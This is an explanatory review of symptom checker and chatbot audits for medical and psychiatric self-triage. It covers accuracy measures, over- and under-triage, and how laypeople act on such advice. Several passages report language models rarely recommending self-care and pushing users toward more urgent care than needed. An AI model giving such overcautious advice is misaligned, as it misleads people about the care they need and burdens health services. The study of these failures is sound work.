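# Psychiatric self-diagnosis with language models: lessons from symptom checker audits

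## What are symptom checkers, and what changes when a chatbot takes their place?

A symptom checker is a website or app that asks a person about symptoms and returns possible conditions, advice on how urgently to seek care, or both. It follows fixed rules or draws on a medical database. Laypeople use it to find out what is wrong with them and whether they need a doctor. Researchers use the term "self-triage" for deciding whether, where and how soon to seek care, and they have audited symptom checkers on it since 2015.

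Many people now take the same questions to a chatbot such as ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini. A chatbot runs on a language model, a system trained on very large amounts of text to write free-form replies. People often ask about mental health, such as whether weeks of low mood amount to depression or whether a frightening thought means they need help tonight. The symptom checker audits are the longest record of how such advice performs, but symptom checkers and chatbots work quite differently.

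### Two sessions compared

Suppose a thirty-year-old woman has slept badly for three weeks, wakes with a pounding heart and has begun to avoid her friends. On a typical symptom checker, she enters her age and sex and picks a main complaint from a list, perhaps palpitations. The program then asks a series of questions in an order set by its rules, such as whether she has chest pain or has fainted. She answers yes, no or not sure, and each answer moves some conditions up the ranking and others down. After a few minutes, a result page might list panic attacks first and an overactive thyroid second, with advice to see a doctor within a few days. The session ends there, and if she repeats it with the same answers, she gets the same page. Kopka and Feufel (2026) note in *How to Evaluate the Accuracy of Symptom Checkers and Diagnostic Decision Support* that some tools accept free text, images or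 laboratory results.

With a chatbot, she types whatever is on her mind, which may include her sleep and heartbeat or only her friends. The chatbot might ask a follow-up question or answer at once based on what she mentioned. Its reply could bring up anxiety, suggest a breathing exercise and recommend a doctor without indicating when to go. Language models also generate text partly at random, so the same message can get a different reply the next time. Kopka and Feufel list this variation among the problems that testers have yet to solve.

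A chatbot also has no result page to mark the end of the exchange. The user can object, add a detail, ask whether it might be bipolar disorder, and return at any hour to ask again. Within one conversation, each reply builds on what came before. The lack of a set endpoint matters for people prone to cyberchondria, which is repeated or excessive online health searching that accompanies or increases distress.

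A chatbot also differs from an ordinary web search. *Consumer and Patient Health Information Seeking With Generative AI Tools* (Alon and Levkovich, 2026) reviewed 27 studies of people who asked these systems health questions, including to make sense of symptoms and find care. A search engine gives the user several pages to compare, while a chatbot gives one finished answer. Because the sources behind that answer are harder to see, users tend to judge it by its clarity and apparent confidence. Still, doubts about credibility were the most common barrier in the review, appearing in 13 of the 27 studies.

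### How many people ask

According to OpenAI's *AI as a Healthcare Ally*, published in January 2026, more than 5% of all ChatGPT messages worldwide are about healthcare. One in four of ChatGPT's more than 800 million regular users asks about healthcare in a given week, and more than 40 million people do so every day. OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT Health*, published the same month, put the weekly number at over 230 million for "health and wellness" questions, which may be a slightly wider category. By July the company's figure had passed 300 million, according to *OpenAI上线ChatGPT Health* (2026) by the Chinese technology outlet IT之家. None of these figures separates mental health from other health topics.

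Rutgers University's *State of the Prompt* provides a partial outside check on OpenAI's figure. It covers 3.4 million ChatGPT conversations that a panel of American volunteers shared with researchers from July 2025 to June 2026. About one in ten was mainly about health and medicine, a larger share than for any other subject. The share was highest around five and six in the morning, at about one in eight. This does not contradict OpenAI's 5%, which is a share of messages rather than conversations.

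Surveys of the general population give lower numbers than OpenAI's polling. OpenAI reports that three in five American adults had used AI tools for health in the previous three months. The health policy organisation KFF (2026) polled 1,343 American adults in February and March and found that 32% had done so in the past year. *From Diagnoses to Treatments, Why Americans Use AI Chatbots for Health* (Kikuchi, Pasquini and Yam, 2026), a Pew Research Center survey of 3,488 adults in June, found that 34% ever use chatbots for health. Part of the gap may come from what people count as using AI, since search engines now put AI-written summaries above their results. About a third of American adults is the safer estimate, because KFF and Pew used nationally representative samples and got similar results. Use is rising quickly. A May poll by KFF (2026) found that 29% used AI for health information at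 least monthly, up from 17% two years earlier.

According to the March KFF report, 16% of all adults had used AI for information or advice about their mental health in the past year. The share was 28% among adults under 30. It was 30% among uninsured adults, compared with 14% among those with insurance. Of those who had asked about mental health, 42% later saw a mental health professional. The rest include people who did not need to, so the figure does not show how many went without care they needed.

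Other surveys report shares that look higher because they start from a smaller group. *One-third of users employ AI for mental health support* (Gawel, 2026) describes a study in which nearly a third of adults who use generative AI had turned to it for help with their mental health, as had almost half of those in severe psychological distress. Estimates for teenagers differ widely. *AI Chatbots Often Used by Teens for Mental Health Advice* (Gotkine, 2026) covers research in which almost one in five adolescents had asked chatbots for mental health advice, while *AI chatbots are becoming part of teenage mental health support* (Sandle, 2026) reports a survey in England in which nearly 3% had turned to one for support. Asking for advice may be a broader category than turning to a chatbot for support, and neither figure should be taken to represent teenagers in general.

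### Diagnosis and triage are separate outputs

A diagnosis identifies a condition, while triage advice covers how soon and where the person should get care. A tool can get one right and the other wrong, because the same condition can be mild or life-threatening and different conditions can need equally urgent care.

If a man with severe depression has stopped eating and drinking, a chatbot that names depression but recommends an appointment next month has the diagnosis right, but its triage is dangerous. A tool can also get the triage right despite a wrong diagnosis. If a student takes a drug and begins to hear voices telling her to jump from a window, a tool that names schizophrenia has probably mistaken the cause, but it is right to send her to an emergency department.

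Kopka and Feufel regard triage advice as arguably more useful to laypeople than a diagnosis, and they built their framework for testing symptom checkers around it. Users seem to seek a diagnosis more often. In the Pew survey, 25% of American adults said they use chatbots to figure out what is causing symptoms, and 15% to help decide whether to go to a doctor. The KFF figures for mental health show a similar pattern: 11% had looked up symptoms or a condition, and 7% had sought help deciding whether to see a professional. Many people who ask what they have may therefore get triage advice they didn't ask for, or none at all.

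### How a vignette audit works

Researchers test these tools mainly with vignettes, short written patient cases that serve as test items. Kopka and Feufel describe the procedure that most studies have followed, with small changes, since the first audit in 2015:

1. The researchers collect cases, often from medical textbooks. The original set had 45: 15 emergencies, 15 that called for a non-urgent visit to a doctor and 15 that people could manage at home.
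2. Physicians decide what the right answer to each case is. This answer is the reference label. In the original audit two physicians rated every case separately and then talked through their disagreements.
3. Someone who took no part in writing the cases enters each one into each tool.
4. The researchers count how often the output matches the label.

The simplest measure is accuracy, the share of cases a tool answers correctly. Accuracy doesn't show which kinds of errors a tool makes. On those 45 cases, a tool that sent everyone to an emergency department and a tool that told everyone to stay at home would both score 33%, but the second would miss every emergency. Auditors therefore use several other measures as well.

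| Term | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Over-triage | Advice to seek more urgent care than the reference label calls for | The label is "see a doctor this week" and the tool advises an ambulance |
| Under-triage | Advice to seek less urgent care than the reference label calls for | The label is "emergency" and the tool advises a routine appointment |
| Sensitivity | The share of true cases that a tool flags | Of 100 users with depression, the tool flags 80: sensitivity is 80% |
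| Specificity | The share of non-cases that a tool correctly leaves unflagged | Of 100 users without depression, the tool leaves 90 unflagged: specificity is 90% |
| Base rate | How common a condition or urgency level is among the people who use the tool | Of 1,000 users, 50 need emergency care: the base rate is 5% |
| Positive predictive value | The share of flagged people, or of diagnoses given, that are correct | The tool flags 140 users as emergencies and 45 of them are: the value is 32% |
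| Kappa | Agreement between raters after a correction for chance, where 1 is perfect and 0 is chance level | Two doctors agree on 70% of cases where chance would produce 50%: kappa is 0.4 |

The base rate, meaning the share of cases that are emergencies, deserves more attention than it usually gets because it affects how many of a tool's warnings are correct. Consider a hypothetical tool with a sensitivity of 90% and a specificity of 90% for emergencies. In a test set where a third of the cases are emergencies, as in the original 45 vignettes, about 82% of its emergency warnings would be correct. If 1,000 real users tried it and 50 of them (an invented figure) had an emergency, it would flag 45 of those 50 but also 95 of the other 950, so only 45 of its 140 warnings, or 32%, would be correct. Its sensitivity and specificity would be unchanged, but about two out of three people it sent to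 hospital would not need to go. Kopka and Feufel criticize the traditional vignette sets because their mix of cases does not match the mix among actual users.

The mix of cases also affects which errors can occur. Nobody can over-triage an emergency or under-triage a self-care case, because those are the highest and lowest levels. A test with many mild cases will therefore tend to show over-triage, while a test made up of emergencies can show only under-triage.

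Auditing a chatbot takes an extra step, because someone has to interpret and classify its reply. For one part of *Single-turn emergency psychiatric triage across 15 frontier AI chatbots*, Weilnhammer, Luettgau and colleagues (2026) asked 15 chatbots, including GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, for a one-sentence recommendation on each of 112 psychiatric cases. Claude Sonnet 4.6, itself one of the 15, then sorted the replies into four levels of urgency, with a separate code for those that recommended a medical assessment without giving a timeframe. Two of the researchers sorted a sample of 240 replies by hand and agreed with each other about 83% of the time. Some of the error such a test measures may therefore come from how the advice is classified.

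### Why psychiatric cases are harder to score

In much of general medicine, an auditor can base the reference label on measurements. Weilnhammer and colleagues cite vital signs, laboratory results and imaging as the usual evidence of urgency. In a psychiatric case, a clinician has to infer the label from the person's reported thoughts, the course of their symptoms, changes in how they function and their circumstances. No blood test confirms depression, although one may rule out a thyroid disorder that resembles it.

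The line between distress and disorder also depends on duration and impairment. Under the American Psychiatric Association's *Diagnostic and Statistical Manual of Mental Disorders*, major depression requires at least five of nine symptoms during the same two weeks, together with significant distress or impairment in daily life. Generalised anxiety disorder requires at least six months of excessive worry. A person who writes that she feels hopeless and cannot sleep has not said how long this has lasted or how it affects her work and family. A vignette that leaves out these details has no correct diagnosis, but one that includes them gives the tool facts that a clinician would have had to ask for. Weilnhammer and colleagues included everything relevant, and their messages to the chatbots had a median length of 564 words.

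Clinicians often disagree about how urgent a case is, even when they have all the facts. Fifty clinicians rated the 112 cases on the four-level scale, with five to eight ratings per case. Two clinicians who read the same case chose the same level 63.1% of the time, compared with about 26% expected by chance. Kappa was 0.50, about halfway between chance and perfect agreement. On 62 cases, at least three quarters of the raters chose the same level. On 48, the ratings fell almost entirely within two neighbouring levels, and on the remaining two they were more widely spread. For nearly half of the cases, then, a chatbot that differs from the label by one level may agree with several clinicians. To allow for this, the researchers ran a second analysis that accepted either neighbouring level on the 48 divided cases. They had no general medical cases for comparison, so they could not determine how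 much worse the disagreement is in psychiatry than elsewhere.

Some people lack insight into their condition. Someone in a manic episode may want help with a plan to sell the house and start an airline, and someone with paranoia may ask how to find a hidden microphone. Neither would have much reason to open a symptom checker, because neither believes they have a symptom, but both might well talk to a chatbot. The subject of the conversation is then the warning sign. To recognise it, a clinician would usually draw on relatives' accounts and knowledge of the person's past, which a chatbot typically does not have. Vignettes capture this situation badly, because a case in the patient's own words must convey something the patient cannot see. Weilnhammer and colleagues wrote roughly a quarter of their messages from the point of view of another person, such as a relative, partly to cover people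 who would be unlikely to start the conversation themselves.

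## How accurate were symptom checkers when researchers audited them?

In the first audit, *Evaluation of symptom checkers for self diagnosis and triage* (2015), Semigran, Linder and colleagues at Harvard Medical School ran 45 vignettes through 23 free English-language symptom checkers. The vignettes covered emergencies such as a blood clot in the lung, non-emergency cases such as a middle ear infection, and self-care cases such as a viral cold. Eleven symptom checkers gave both a diagnosis and triage advice, eight gave only a diagnosis, and four gave only triage advice. Some could not process every case, which left 770 diagnostic results and 532 triage results.

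The symptom checkers put the correct diagnosis first in 34% of the results. They listed it somewhere in their first 20 suggestions in 58%, although a user learns little from a list of 20 conditions. The Harvard team later compared the same products with physicians on 43 vignettes, and the physicians named the correct diagnosis first 72% of the time, according to *Digital and online symptom checkers and health assessment/triage services*, a review by Chambers, Cantrell and colleagues (2019).

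Triage advice was correct in 57% of the results. It was correct for 80% of emergencies, 55% of non-emergency cases, and 33% of self-care cases. The products recommended professional care for two out of three cases that people could have managed at home. Semigran and colleagues concluded that the advice was generally too cautious.

The Harvard Gazette's *Self diagnosis on internet not good practice* (2015) reports that the US National Institutes of Health paid for the audit. One of the 23 products used a Harvard Medical School health guide, but none of the audit's authors had worked on that product.

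### The same vignettes five years later

In *Triage Accuracy of Symptom Checker Apps*, Schmieding, Kopka and colleagues (2022) repeated the audit in 2020 with the same vignettes and reference labels. They found 22 symptom checkers that gave triage advice. Two physicians added details that the products might ask for, such as when the main complaint began and how severe the pain was. A research assistant with no clinical training then entered the cases between June and December.

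Overall triage accuracy had changed little in five years. The median product gave correct triage advice for 55.8% of the vignettes it could process, compared with 59.1% in 2015. (The 2015 median is the score of the middle product, whereas the 57% above pools all 532 results.) Only eight of the 15 products that gave triage advice in 2015 were still available. Five of those eight had improved, and their median rose slightly, from 55.9% to 58.3%. Among products that could recommend self-care, the median was 59.5% in both years.

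Diagnosis seemed to improve. The median product now put the correct condition first for 45.5% of the vignettes, up from 35.5%, and six of the seven products that gave diagnoses in both audits scored higher. But the vignettes had been public since 2015, and Schmieding and colleagues warn that developers may have trained their products on them. Another audit from 2020, by Hill and colleagues in Australia, used a partly different set of 48 vignettes and found a median of only 34.3%. These results leave it unclear whether the products had become better at diagnosis or only better at the 2015 vignettes.

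### How the errors changed direction

The products' triage score held steady, but the kinds of mistakes they made changed considerably. Schmieding and colleagues show this in two tables that compare the products' advice with the reference label. Both tables exclude products that never recommended self-care.

Triage advice from 11 symptom checkers in 2015:

| Advice given | Label: emergency (130 results) | Label: non-emergency (128 results) | Label: self-care (127 results) |
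|---|---|---|---|
| Emergency care | 103 (79%) | 41 (32%) | 23 (18%) |
| Non-emergency care | 22 (17%) | 74 (58%) | 46 (36%) |
| Self-care | 5 (4%) | 13 (10%) | 58 (46%) |

Triage advice from 17 symptom checkers in 2020:

| Advice given | Label: emergency (202 results) | Label: non-emergency (205 results) | Label: self-care (193 results) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Emergency care | 116 (57%) | 26 (13%) | 6 (3%) |
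| Non-emergency care | 80 (40%) | 147 (72%) | 99 (51%) |
| Self-care | 6 (3%) | 32 (16%) | 88 (46%) |

Each column shows the advice for cases with the same reference label. In the first column for 2015, the products advised emergency care in 103 of 130 emergency results, a non-emergency visit in 22 and self-care in five. Correct results lie on the diagonal from the top left to the bottom right. Results above it are over-triage, and those below it are under-triage.

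The 2015 table has 110 over-triage errors (41, 23 and 46) and 40 under-triage errors (22, 5 and 13), a ratio of 2.75 to 1. The paper gives the under-triage total as 39, and therefore the ratio as 2.82 to 1, but the difference does not affect the conclusion. In 2020 there were 131 over-triage errors and 118 under-triage errors, a ratio of 1.11 to 1.

The two tables cover different numbers of products, so shares are easier to compare than counts. Between 2015 and 2020, the share of correct results fell from 61.0% to 58.5%. Over-triage fell from 28.6% of all results to 21.8%, while under-triage rose from 10.4% to 19.7%. The products were wrong about as often in 2020 as in 2015, but their errors were almost twice as likely to be under-triage, which can leave someone with too little care.

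Most of the increase came from emergencies. The products missed 27 of 130 (21%) in 2015 and 86 of 202 (43%) in 2020. They rarely told these patients to stay at home in either year, but they recommended a non-emergency visit much more often in 2020. That category includes most of what other auditors call urgent care, so some of the 80 results that recommended such a visit in 2020 may have advised an appointment soon, though even that could be too late for a blood clot in the lung.

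There were also far fewer false alarms. The products advised emergency care in 25% of the results for non-emergency cases in 2015, and in 8% in 2020. Emergency advice was therefore more likely to be right, and its positive predictive value on these vignettes rose from 62% to 78%. The median product's sensitivity for emergencies fell from 85.7% to 51.9%, while its specificity rose from 82.1% to 93.3%. Its accuracy in telling emergencies from other cases hardly changed, at 78.6% in 2015 and 80.0% in 2020. One would expect this pattern if developers had made their products less likely to advise emergency care without making them better at recognising emergencies.

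For self-care cases, the products gave the right advice 46% of the time in both 2015 and 2020. In 2020, they sent fewer of these cases to an emergency department but more to a doctor. The 46% for 2015 is higher than the 33% that Semigran and colleagues reported because their figure includes the four products that never recommended self-care. One of those, iTriage, advised emergency care every time and so scored 33% across all the vignettes, the lowest score of any product in the 2015 audit.

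Some of the change may come from the audits' methods. The 2020 team excluded apps with fewer than 100,000 downloads or a rating below four stars, and had one person enter all the cases. When a product gave different urgency levels for different possible diagnoses, the 2015 team counted the most urgent level, while the 2020 team counted the level for the first diagnosis. This difference could create extra under-triage, but it affected only three products, two of which are not in the table because they never recommended self-care.

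Other tests from 2020 also found more missed emergencies than the 2015 audit did. Schmieding and colleagues calculated a median sensitivity of 61.5% from Hill's data. Ceney, Tolond and colleagues tested 12 products in February and March 2020 and found correct advice in 71% of emergency results (*Accuracy of online symptom checkers and the potential impact on service utilisation*, 2021). The shift towards under-triage was therefore probably real, although its size depends on which products and cases the researchers chose.

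### Wrong advice with the right diagnosis

In 2015, symptom checkers ranked the right diagnosis first and also gave triage advice in 151 results. The advice was wrong in 57 of them (38%). In 2020, it was wrong in 88 of 234 (also 38%). Over-triage, which means advising more urgent care than needed, accounted for 52 of the 57 errors in 2015 but only 46 of the 88 in 2020. So even when symptom checkers ranked the right diagnosis first, they were more likely to understate its urgency in 2020 than in 2015.

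One possible cause of the errors is that developers assigned the wrong level of urgency to a condition. Another is that health systems differ in where they treat the same illness, so advice that is wrong in one country may be right in another. Schmieding and colleagues doubt that differences between countries explain all of the errors, because many concerned whether a case was an emergency, and they expect countries to differ little on that.

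The products with the best diagnoses did not reliably give the best triage advice. Differences in diagnostic accuracy explained less than 2% of the variation in triage accuracy between products in the 2015 audit, almost none when Schmieding and colleagues repeated it, and about 18% in Hill's data. A high diagnostic score is therefore very weak evidence that a product sends people to the right place.

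### Products differed more than years

The median triage score changed by about three percentage points in five years. In the 2015 audit, the best product scored 78% and the worst 33%, a gap of 45 points. The audit tested each product on at most 45 cases, so these scores are rough. The 95% confidence intervals are 19% to 48% for the worst product and 64% to 91% for the best. Since they do not overlap, chance is unlikely to explain the whole gap.

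Ceney and colleagues found that triage accuracy varied even more, from 35.6% to 90.0%, and averaged 57.7%, close to the 2015 result. They used 44 of the original vignettes and added six, partly because the original set underrepresented common conditions such as depression. Products put the correct diagnosis first in 22% to 72% of cases. Those that asked more questions tended to do better at diagnosis, but the number of questions had no significant relationship with triage accuracy. The product least accurate at diagnosis asked about ten questions on average and took 38 seconds, while the most accurate asked about 46 and took more than three and a half minutes. Ceney and colleagues describe their study as industry-funded.

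*Accuracy of online symptom assessment applications, large language models, and laypeople* (Kopka, von Kalckreuth and Feufel, 2025) provides the widest comparison, covering 19 studies of triage advice. Accuracy ranged from 11.5% to 90.0% for individual symptom checkers and from 57.8% to 76.0% for language models. Laypeople deciding without help averaged between 47.3% and 62.4%, depending on the study. The language models included GPT-3 and GPT-4, which are several generations older than the leading models of December 2026. The language models' narrower range is weak evidence that they are more consistent than symptom checkers, because only a few studies tested them, and most of those used closely related models on the original vignettes or adaptations of them. The review also found a high or unclear risk of bias in 17 of the 19 studies, most often because they used clear-cut, invented cases.

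Differences between products do not explain all of this variation. Symptomate scored 11.5% in one study and 77.8% in another. *The diagnostic and triage accuracy of digital and online symptom checker tools* (Wallace, Chan and colleagues, 2022) reviewed ten studies and found similar variation for diagnosis. WebMD's rate of correct first diagnoses ranged from 3% for patients with hepatitis C to 53% for a general set of vignettes. A product's accuracy therefore has to be interpreted alongside the cases used to test it. The best evidence that products differ comes from studies like those of Semigran and Ceney, which tested every product on the same cases and scored them the same way.

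### Accurate advice and "safe" advice

Scoring rules can change a result as much as the choice of cases. Symptomate's 11.5% comes from *How accurate are digital symptom assessment apps for suggesting conditions* (Gilbert, Mehl and colleagues, 2020), which also rated 97.8% of the app's urgency advice as safe.

Gilbert and colleagues tested eight apps on 200 vignettes in late 2019, using six levels of urgency: an ambulance, an emergency department, primary care within four hours, primary care the same day, non-urgent primary care, and care at home. They counted advice as safe if it matched the reference label, was more urgent, or was one level less urgent. An app could therefore advise someone who should go to an emergency department to see a family doctor within four hours and still pass. An app that sent everyone to an emergency department would score 100%. The safety figures exclude vignettes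 for which an app gave no advice. The seven apps with comparable advice averaged 90.1%, while seven general practitioners who assessed the same cases by telephone averaged 97.0%.

Wallace and colleagues included the 90.1% from Gilbert's audit in their review as a measure of triage accuracy. They report a range of 48.8% to 90.1% across studies, but the next highest figure in their table is 66.7%. Kopka and colleagues list the same audit at 25.9%, the lowest average in their review, so readers who see only the two reviews can't tell whether the audit found unusually good or unusually poor triage advice.

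The safety measure that Ceney and colleagues used has a similar problem. It counts advice as safe if it is correct or more urgent than necessary. By this standard 82.6% of the advice was safe, although only 57.7% was correct. Safety fell as urgency rose, from 100% for self-care cases to 72% for emergencies, which Ceney and colleagues found worrying. The 100% was guaranteed, because no advice is less urgent than self-care. The 72% is more informative, since it means the products under-triaged more than a quarter of the emergencies.

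Average accuracy is just as incomplete a measure for language models. In the studies that Kopka and colleagues reviewed, these models were right on average in 94.1% of non-emergency cases and 66.7% of emergencies, but in only 10.8% of self-care cases, compared with 42.1% for symptom checkers. An overall score of about 70% doesn't show that the language models of that period rarely told people they could stay at home.

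Most of the Gilbert audit's authors worked for Ada Health, which makes one of the eight apps tested. Ada included the correct condition in its first three suggestions for 70.5% of the vignettes. The next best app, Buoy, did so for 43.0%, and the general practitioners averaged 82.1%. To limit bias, separate panels of physicians set the reference labels, and the physicians who entered the cases had never worked for Ada. However, two Ada employees helped write the vignettes, and the company's staff chose which apps to compare. Ada may well have been the best of the eight at diagnosis, but a team without a stake in the result should confirm a lead that large.

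### Questions the products did not ask

A symptom checker can also give the right advice without checking for danger. Doctors routinely ask about "red flags", symptoms that point to a rare but serious cause of a common complaint. With back pain, for example, they look for signs of pressure on the nerves at the base of the spine, which needs urgent treatment. In psychiatry, they ask people with low mood about suicidal thoughts for the same reason.

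*Evaluating the use of red flags by online symptom checkers* (Sutaria, Devakumar and colleagues, 2025) tested whether four products used in the UK asked such questions. The researchers chose Ada, Babylon, Healthily and Symptomate because these had performed well in earlier tests. Two laypeople each entered 51 vignettes into every product between August and December 2022, and four primary care doctors assessed the same cases on paper.

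On the usual measure, the symptom checkers came fairly close to the doctors. They recognised an average of 76.9% of the emergencies, compared with 85.7% for the doctors, a difference that could be due to chance. Individual symptom checkers ranged from 52% for Babylon to 93% for Ada. They also correctly left an average of 83.3% of the other cases to primary care, compared with 91.9% for the doctors.

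The gap was much wider for red flags. Two other doctors had identified 77 red flags to ask about across the 37 non-emergency cases. On average, the four doctors taking the test covered 71.8% of them in their questions, and the symptom checkers covered 36.9%. The comparison somewhat favours the doctors, because they could read the whole vignette before choosing their questions, whereas a symptom checker has only what the user has entered so far.

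An ordinary vignette audit would miss this weakness. About 95% of lower back pain in primary care has no specific cause, so a product that never asks about red flags can still be right about nearly every patient with back pain. It would fail the few who have something serious, and a set of 45 or 50 vignettes may include none of them. Sutaria and colleagues could not test whether a red flag would have changed the products' advice, so asking more questions may not be enough to make a product safer.

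Healthily asked about 60.4% of red flags, the most in the study, while Ada asked about 26.6%. At least one author of the study was affiliated with Healthily, and Ada had come first on diagnosis in the audit by its own staff. Both results may be right, but both involve a company's own choice of what to measure.

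## Do people make better decisions with the tool's advice?

A vignette audit measures the advice a tool gives, but the benefit or harm depends on what the user does with it. Most users also have some idea of how urgent their problem is before they ask. Schmieding, Mörgeli and colleagues (2021) tested laypeople's own judgement in *Benchmarking Triage Capability of Symptom Checkers Against That of Medical Laypersons*. In March 2020, they gave the 45 vignettes from the first audit to 91 American adults with no professional medical training. They reworded the cases in plain language, changing "rhinorrhea" to "runny nose", for example, and paid a bonus to anyone who triaged at least 58% of them correctly.

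The participants averaged 60.9%, slightly above the 58.0% that 15 symptom checkers had averaged in 2015.

| Reference label | Laypeople without help | 15 symptom checkers (2015) |
|---|---|---|
| Emergency | 67.5% | 80.6% |
| Non-emergency | 68.4% | 58.5% |
| Self-care | 46.7% | 30.6% |
| All cases | 60.9% | 58.0% |

The symptom checkers recognised more emergencies than laypeople did, but they also advised emergency care in 25% of the results for self-care cases, compared with 4% for laypeople. Only five of the 15 products beat most of the laypeople. The advantage in emergencies may not have lasted, because the median symptom checker recognised 51.9% of emergencies when researchers repeated the audit in 2020.

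Within each level of urgency, the cases that laypeople found hard were mostly different from the ones that symptom checkers got wrong. A person using a tool could therefore avoid some of the mistakes that either would make alone, provided the person can tell when to follow its advice.

### Most mistakes come with confidence

*The Triage Capability of Laypersons* (Kopka, Feufel and colleagues, 2022) also compared how certain the 91 participants felt after each vignette with whether their answers were right. People felt rather or very certain about 83% of their decisions. They were right more often when certain (62.5%) than when uncertain (52.9%), but they felt certain about 1,267 of their 1,603 wrong answers (79%). Someone who consulted a tool only when uncertain would therefore use it for about a fifth of the decisions they would get wrong on their own.

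Participants were certain in 82% of their over-triage errors and 75% of their under-triage errors. Advice may therefore be less effective at preventing unnecessary visits than at prompting necessary ones. The vignettes included no mental health problems. Misplaced certainty could be a larger obstacle in psychiatry, since a person in a manic episode may be sure that nothing is wrong.

### Decisions before and after advice

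*Technology-supported self-triage decision making* (Kopka, Wang and colleagues, 2025) tested whether advice improves people's decisions. In March 2024, the researchers recruited 600 adults in Germany without professional medical training. Each participant read one of 27 cases that real patients had written while deciding whether to seek care. Participants chose between emergency care, a doctor's visit and self-care, then saw advice from either the symptom checker Ada or ChatGPT and chose again.

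The researchers picked Ada because it had done well in earlier audits. Three people separately entered each case into Ada, and participants saw the majority result. ChatGPT received each case in a standard message that asked how urgent the problem was and whether to see a doctor. The paper does not name the ChatGPT version, but any version from March 2024 is far older than the leading models of December 2026.

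The share of correct decisions rose from 53.2% to 64.5% with Ada's advice but stayed about the same with ChatGPT's, going from 54.8% to 54.2%.

| Reference label | Before Ada | After Ada | Before ChatGPT | After ChatGPT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Emergency | 63.6% | 81.8% | 68.2% | 90.9% |
| Non-emergency | 82.8% | 83.4% | 83.8% | 85.7% |
| Self-care | 13.1% | 36.9% | 16.3% | 8.1% |
| All cases | 53.2% | 64.5% | 54.8% | 54.2% |

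Most of Ada's benefit came from self-care cases. Based on the percentages, 34 more people in the Ada group were right after the advice than before, and 29 of them had a self-care case. The large rise for emergencies could be due to chance, because only about 22 people in each group had an emergency case.

Decisions in the ChatGPT group did not improve overall. About eight more people were right about emergencies and non-emergencies, but ten fewer recognised that self-care was enough. Of the 50 people who changed their minds after reading ChatGPT's advice, 39 chose more urgent care, whereas 48 of the 80 who changed their minds after reading Ada's chose less urgent care. Language models of that period rarely recommended self-care, so the lack of improvement may be due more to ChatGPT's cautious advice than to people ignoring it.

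Ada on its own triaged 19 of the 27 cases correctly, or about 70%, so its users gained roughly two thirds of what they could have gained by always adopting its advice. The trial had no group that decided twice without advice, so some of the change may come from looking at the case a second time. This probably does not explain much, because the ChatGPT group also looked twice and did not improve overall.

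Kopka and colleagues also conclude that people often stuck to a correct decision when the advice was wrong. This conclusion is less certain because other counts in the same analysis do not add up. The paper lists 170 people who were wrong at first and then received correct advice from Ada, but only about 141 people in that group were wrong at first.

### Why correct advice may not change a decision

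Of the participants who saw Ada's advice, 73% kept their first choice, as did 83% of those who saw ChatGPT's. The researchers also interviewed 24 people while they used one of the two tools, to understand how people weigh such advice. The interviewees were friends, relatives and wider contacts of the interviewers, and 17 had a university degree, so they may not be typical users.

The interviewees used the tools to gather information and narrow the possibilities, but they made the final decision themselves. They checked the advice against their own experience and accepted it most easily when the two agreed. When they didn't, some looked for more information and others gave up and decided to see a doctor soon. One participant had been fairly sure that a case was not urgent, then felt confused because ChatGPT listed the worst possibilities first. A reply that correctly recommends self-care could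 therefore still lead someone to see a doctor if it opens with frightening diseases.

The wording also mattered. One interviewee dismissed ChatGPT's reply as generic because it repeated points the case had already covered, such as whether the symptoms were new. Others liked Ada's estimates of how many people out of 100 with similar symptoms had each condition, and wanted them from ChatGPT too. Some trusted Ada because it was an approved medical device, and others trusted ChatGPT because it felt like talking to a person, though neither reason shows whether a particular piece of advice is right.

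Newer models can still leave people unsure what to do. *CARE-Bench* (2026), a test of triage advice for patients, includes a May 2026 reply from ChatGPT-5.5 that gives relevant medical information but no action a layperson could easily pick out. The chatbot should have asked for the missing details and given brief safety precautions. This is a single example, so it does not show how common the problem is.

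### Emergency patients who entered their own symptoms

The people in the German trial judged someone else's symptoms and saw a finished result, whereas real users have to describe their own symptoms, often while they feel ill. Two hospital studies tested this step with emergency department patients.

In autumn 2019, Fraser, Cohan and colleagues asked 40 patients at Rhode Island Hospital to use Ada before seeing a physician (*Evaluation of Diagnostic and Triage Accuracy and Usability of a Symptom Checker*, 2022). The study excluded patients who were critically ill or had injuries or mental health problems. Three emergency physicians then reviewed Ada's triage advice for the 37 patients with usable data. By majority vote, they fully agreed with it for 23 patients (62%), judged it safe but too cautious for nine (24%) and judged it unsafe for five (14%).

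With so few patients, the true share of unsafe advice could plausibly be anywhere from about 6% to 28%. Eight patients received advice that at least one of the three physicians called unsafe, but all three called it unsafe for only two. Fraser had earlier advised on the audit led by Ada's staff.

*Comparison of Two Symptom Checkers (Ada and Symptoma) in the Emergency Department* (Knitza, Hasanaj and colleagues, 2024) reports a larger study in which neither manufacturer was involved. The analysis covered 437 patients at University Hospital Erlangen in Germany, who completed both symptom checkers in random order between April and November 2021. The exact discharge diagnosis came first in Ada's list for 14% of patients and in Symptoma's for 4%. When the reviewers also accepted plausible diagnoses, the figures rose to 58% and 38%. Ada failed to suggest a potentially life-threatening diagnosis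 in 13% of patients and Symptoma in 14%.

Only Ada gave triage advice. Its advice matched the physicians' category for 34% of patients, was too urgent for 53% and was not urgent enough for 13%. The advice was right for 86 of the 117 emergencies (74%) but for none of the 15 patients who could have managed at home.

Agreement was 62% in Rhode Island and 34% in Erlangen, partly because the physicians scored the advice differently. In Rhode Island, they judged whether the advice was reasonable given what the patient had entered. In Erlangen, two physicians assigned each patient to one of four categories, and Ada's advice had to match theirs to count as agreement. Ada under-triaged nearly the same share of patients in both studies, but chest pain was the most common complaint in Erlangen, so the result may not apply to other patients.

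About a quarter of the Erlangen patients asked staff for help with each app, which someone at home could not do. Patients in both studies had already decided to go to hospital, and they never saw the apps' results. The studies therefore test Ada with real patients' answers, but they cannot show whether its advice would have led anyone who needed care to stay at home.

### Conversations with a chatbot

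In the most informative experiment on chatbots, people talked to the chatbot themselves and then made their own decisions. *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* (Bean, Payne and colleagues, 2026) describes this trial, which ran between August and October 2024 with 1,298 British adults. The researchers randomly assigned participants to GPT-4o, Llama 3, Command R+ or a control group that could use whatever they normally would at home, mostly a web search or their own knowledge. Each participant received one or two of ten medical scenarios, named the conditions they suspected and chose one of five levels of care, from staying at home to calling an ambulance.

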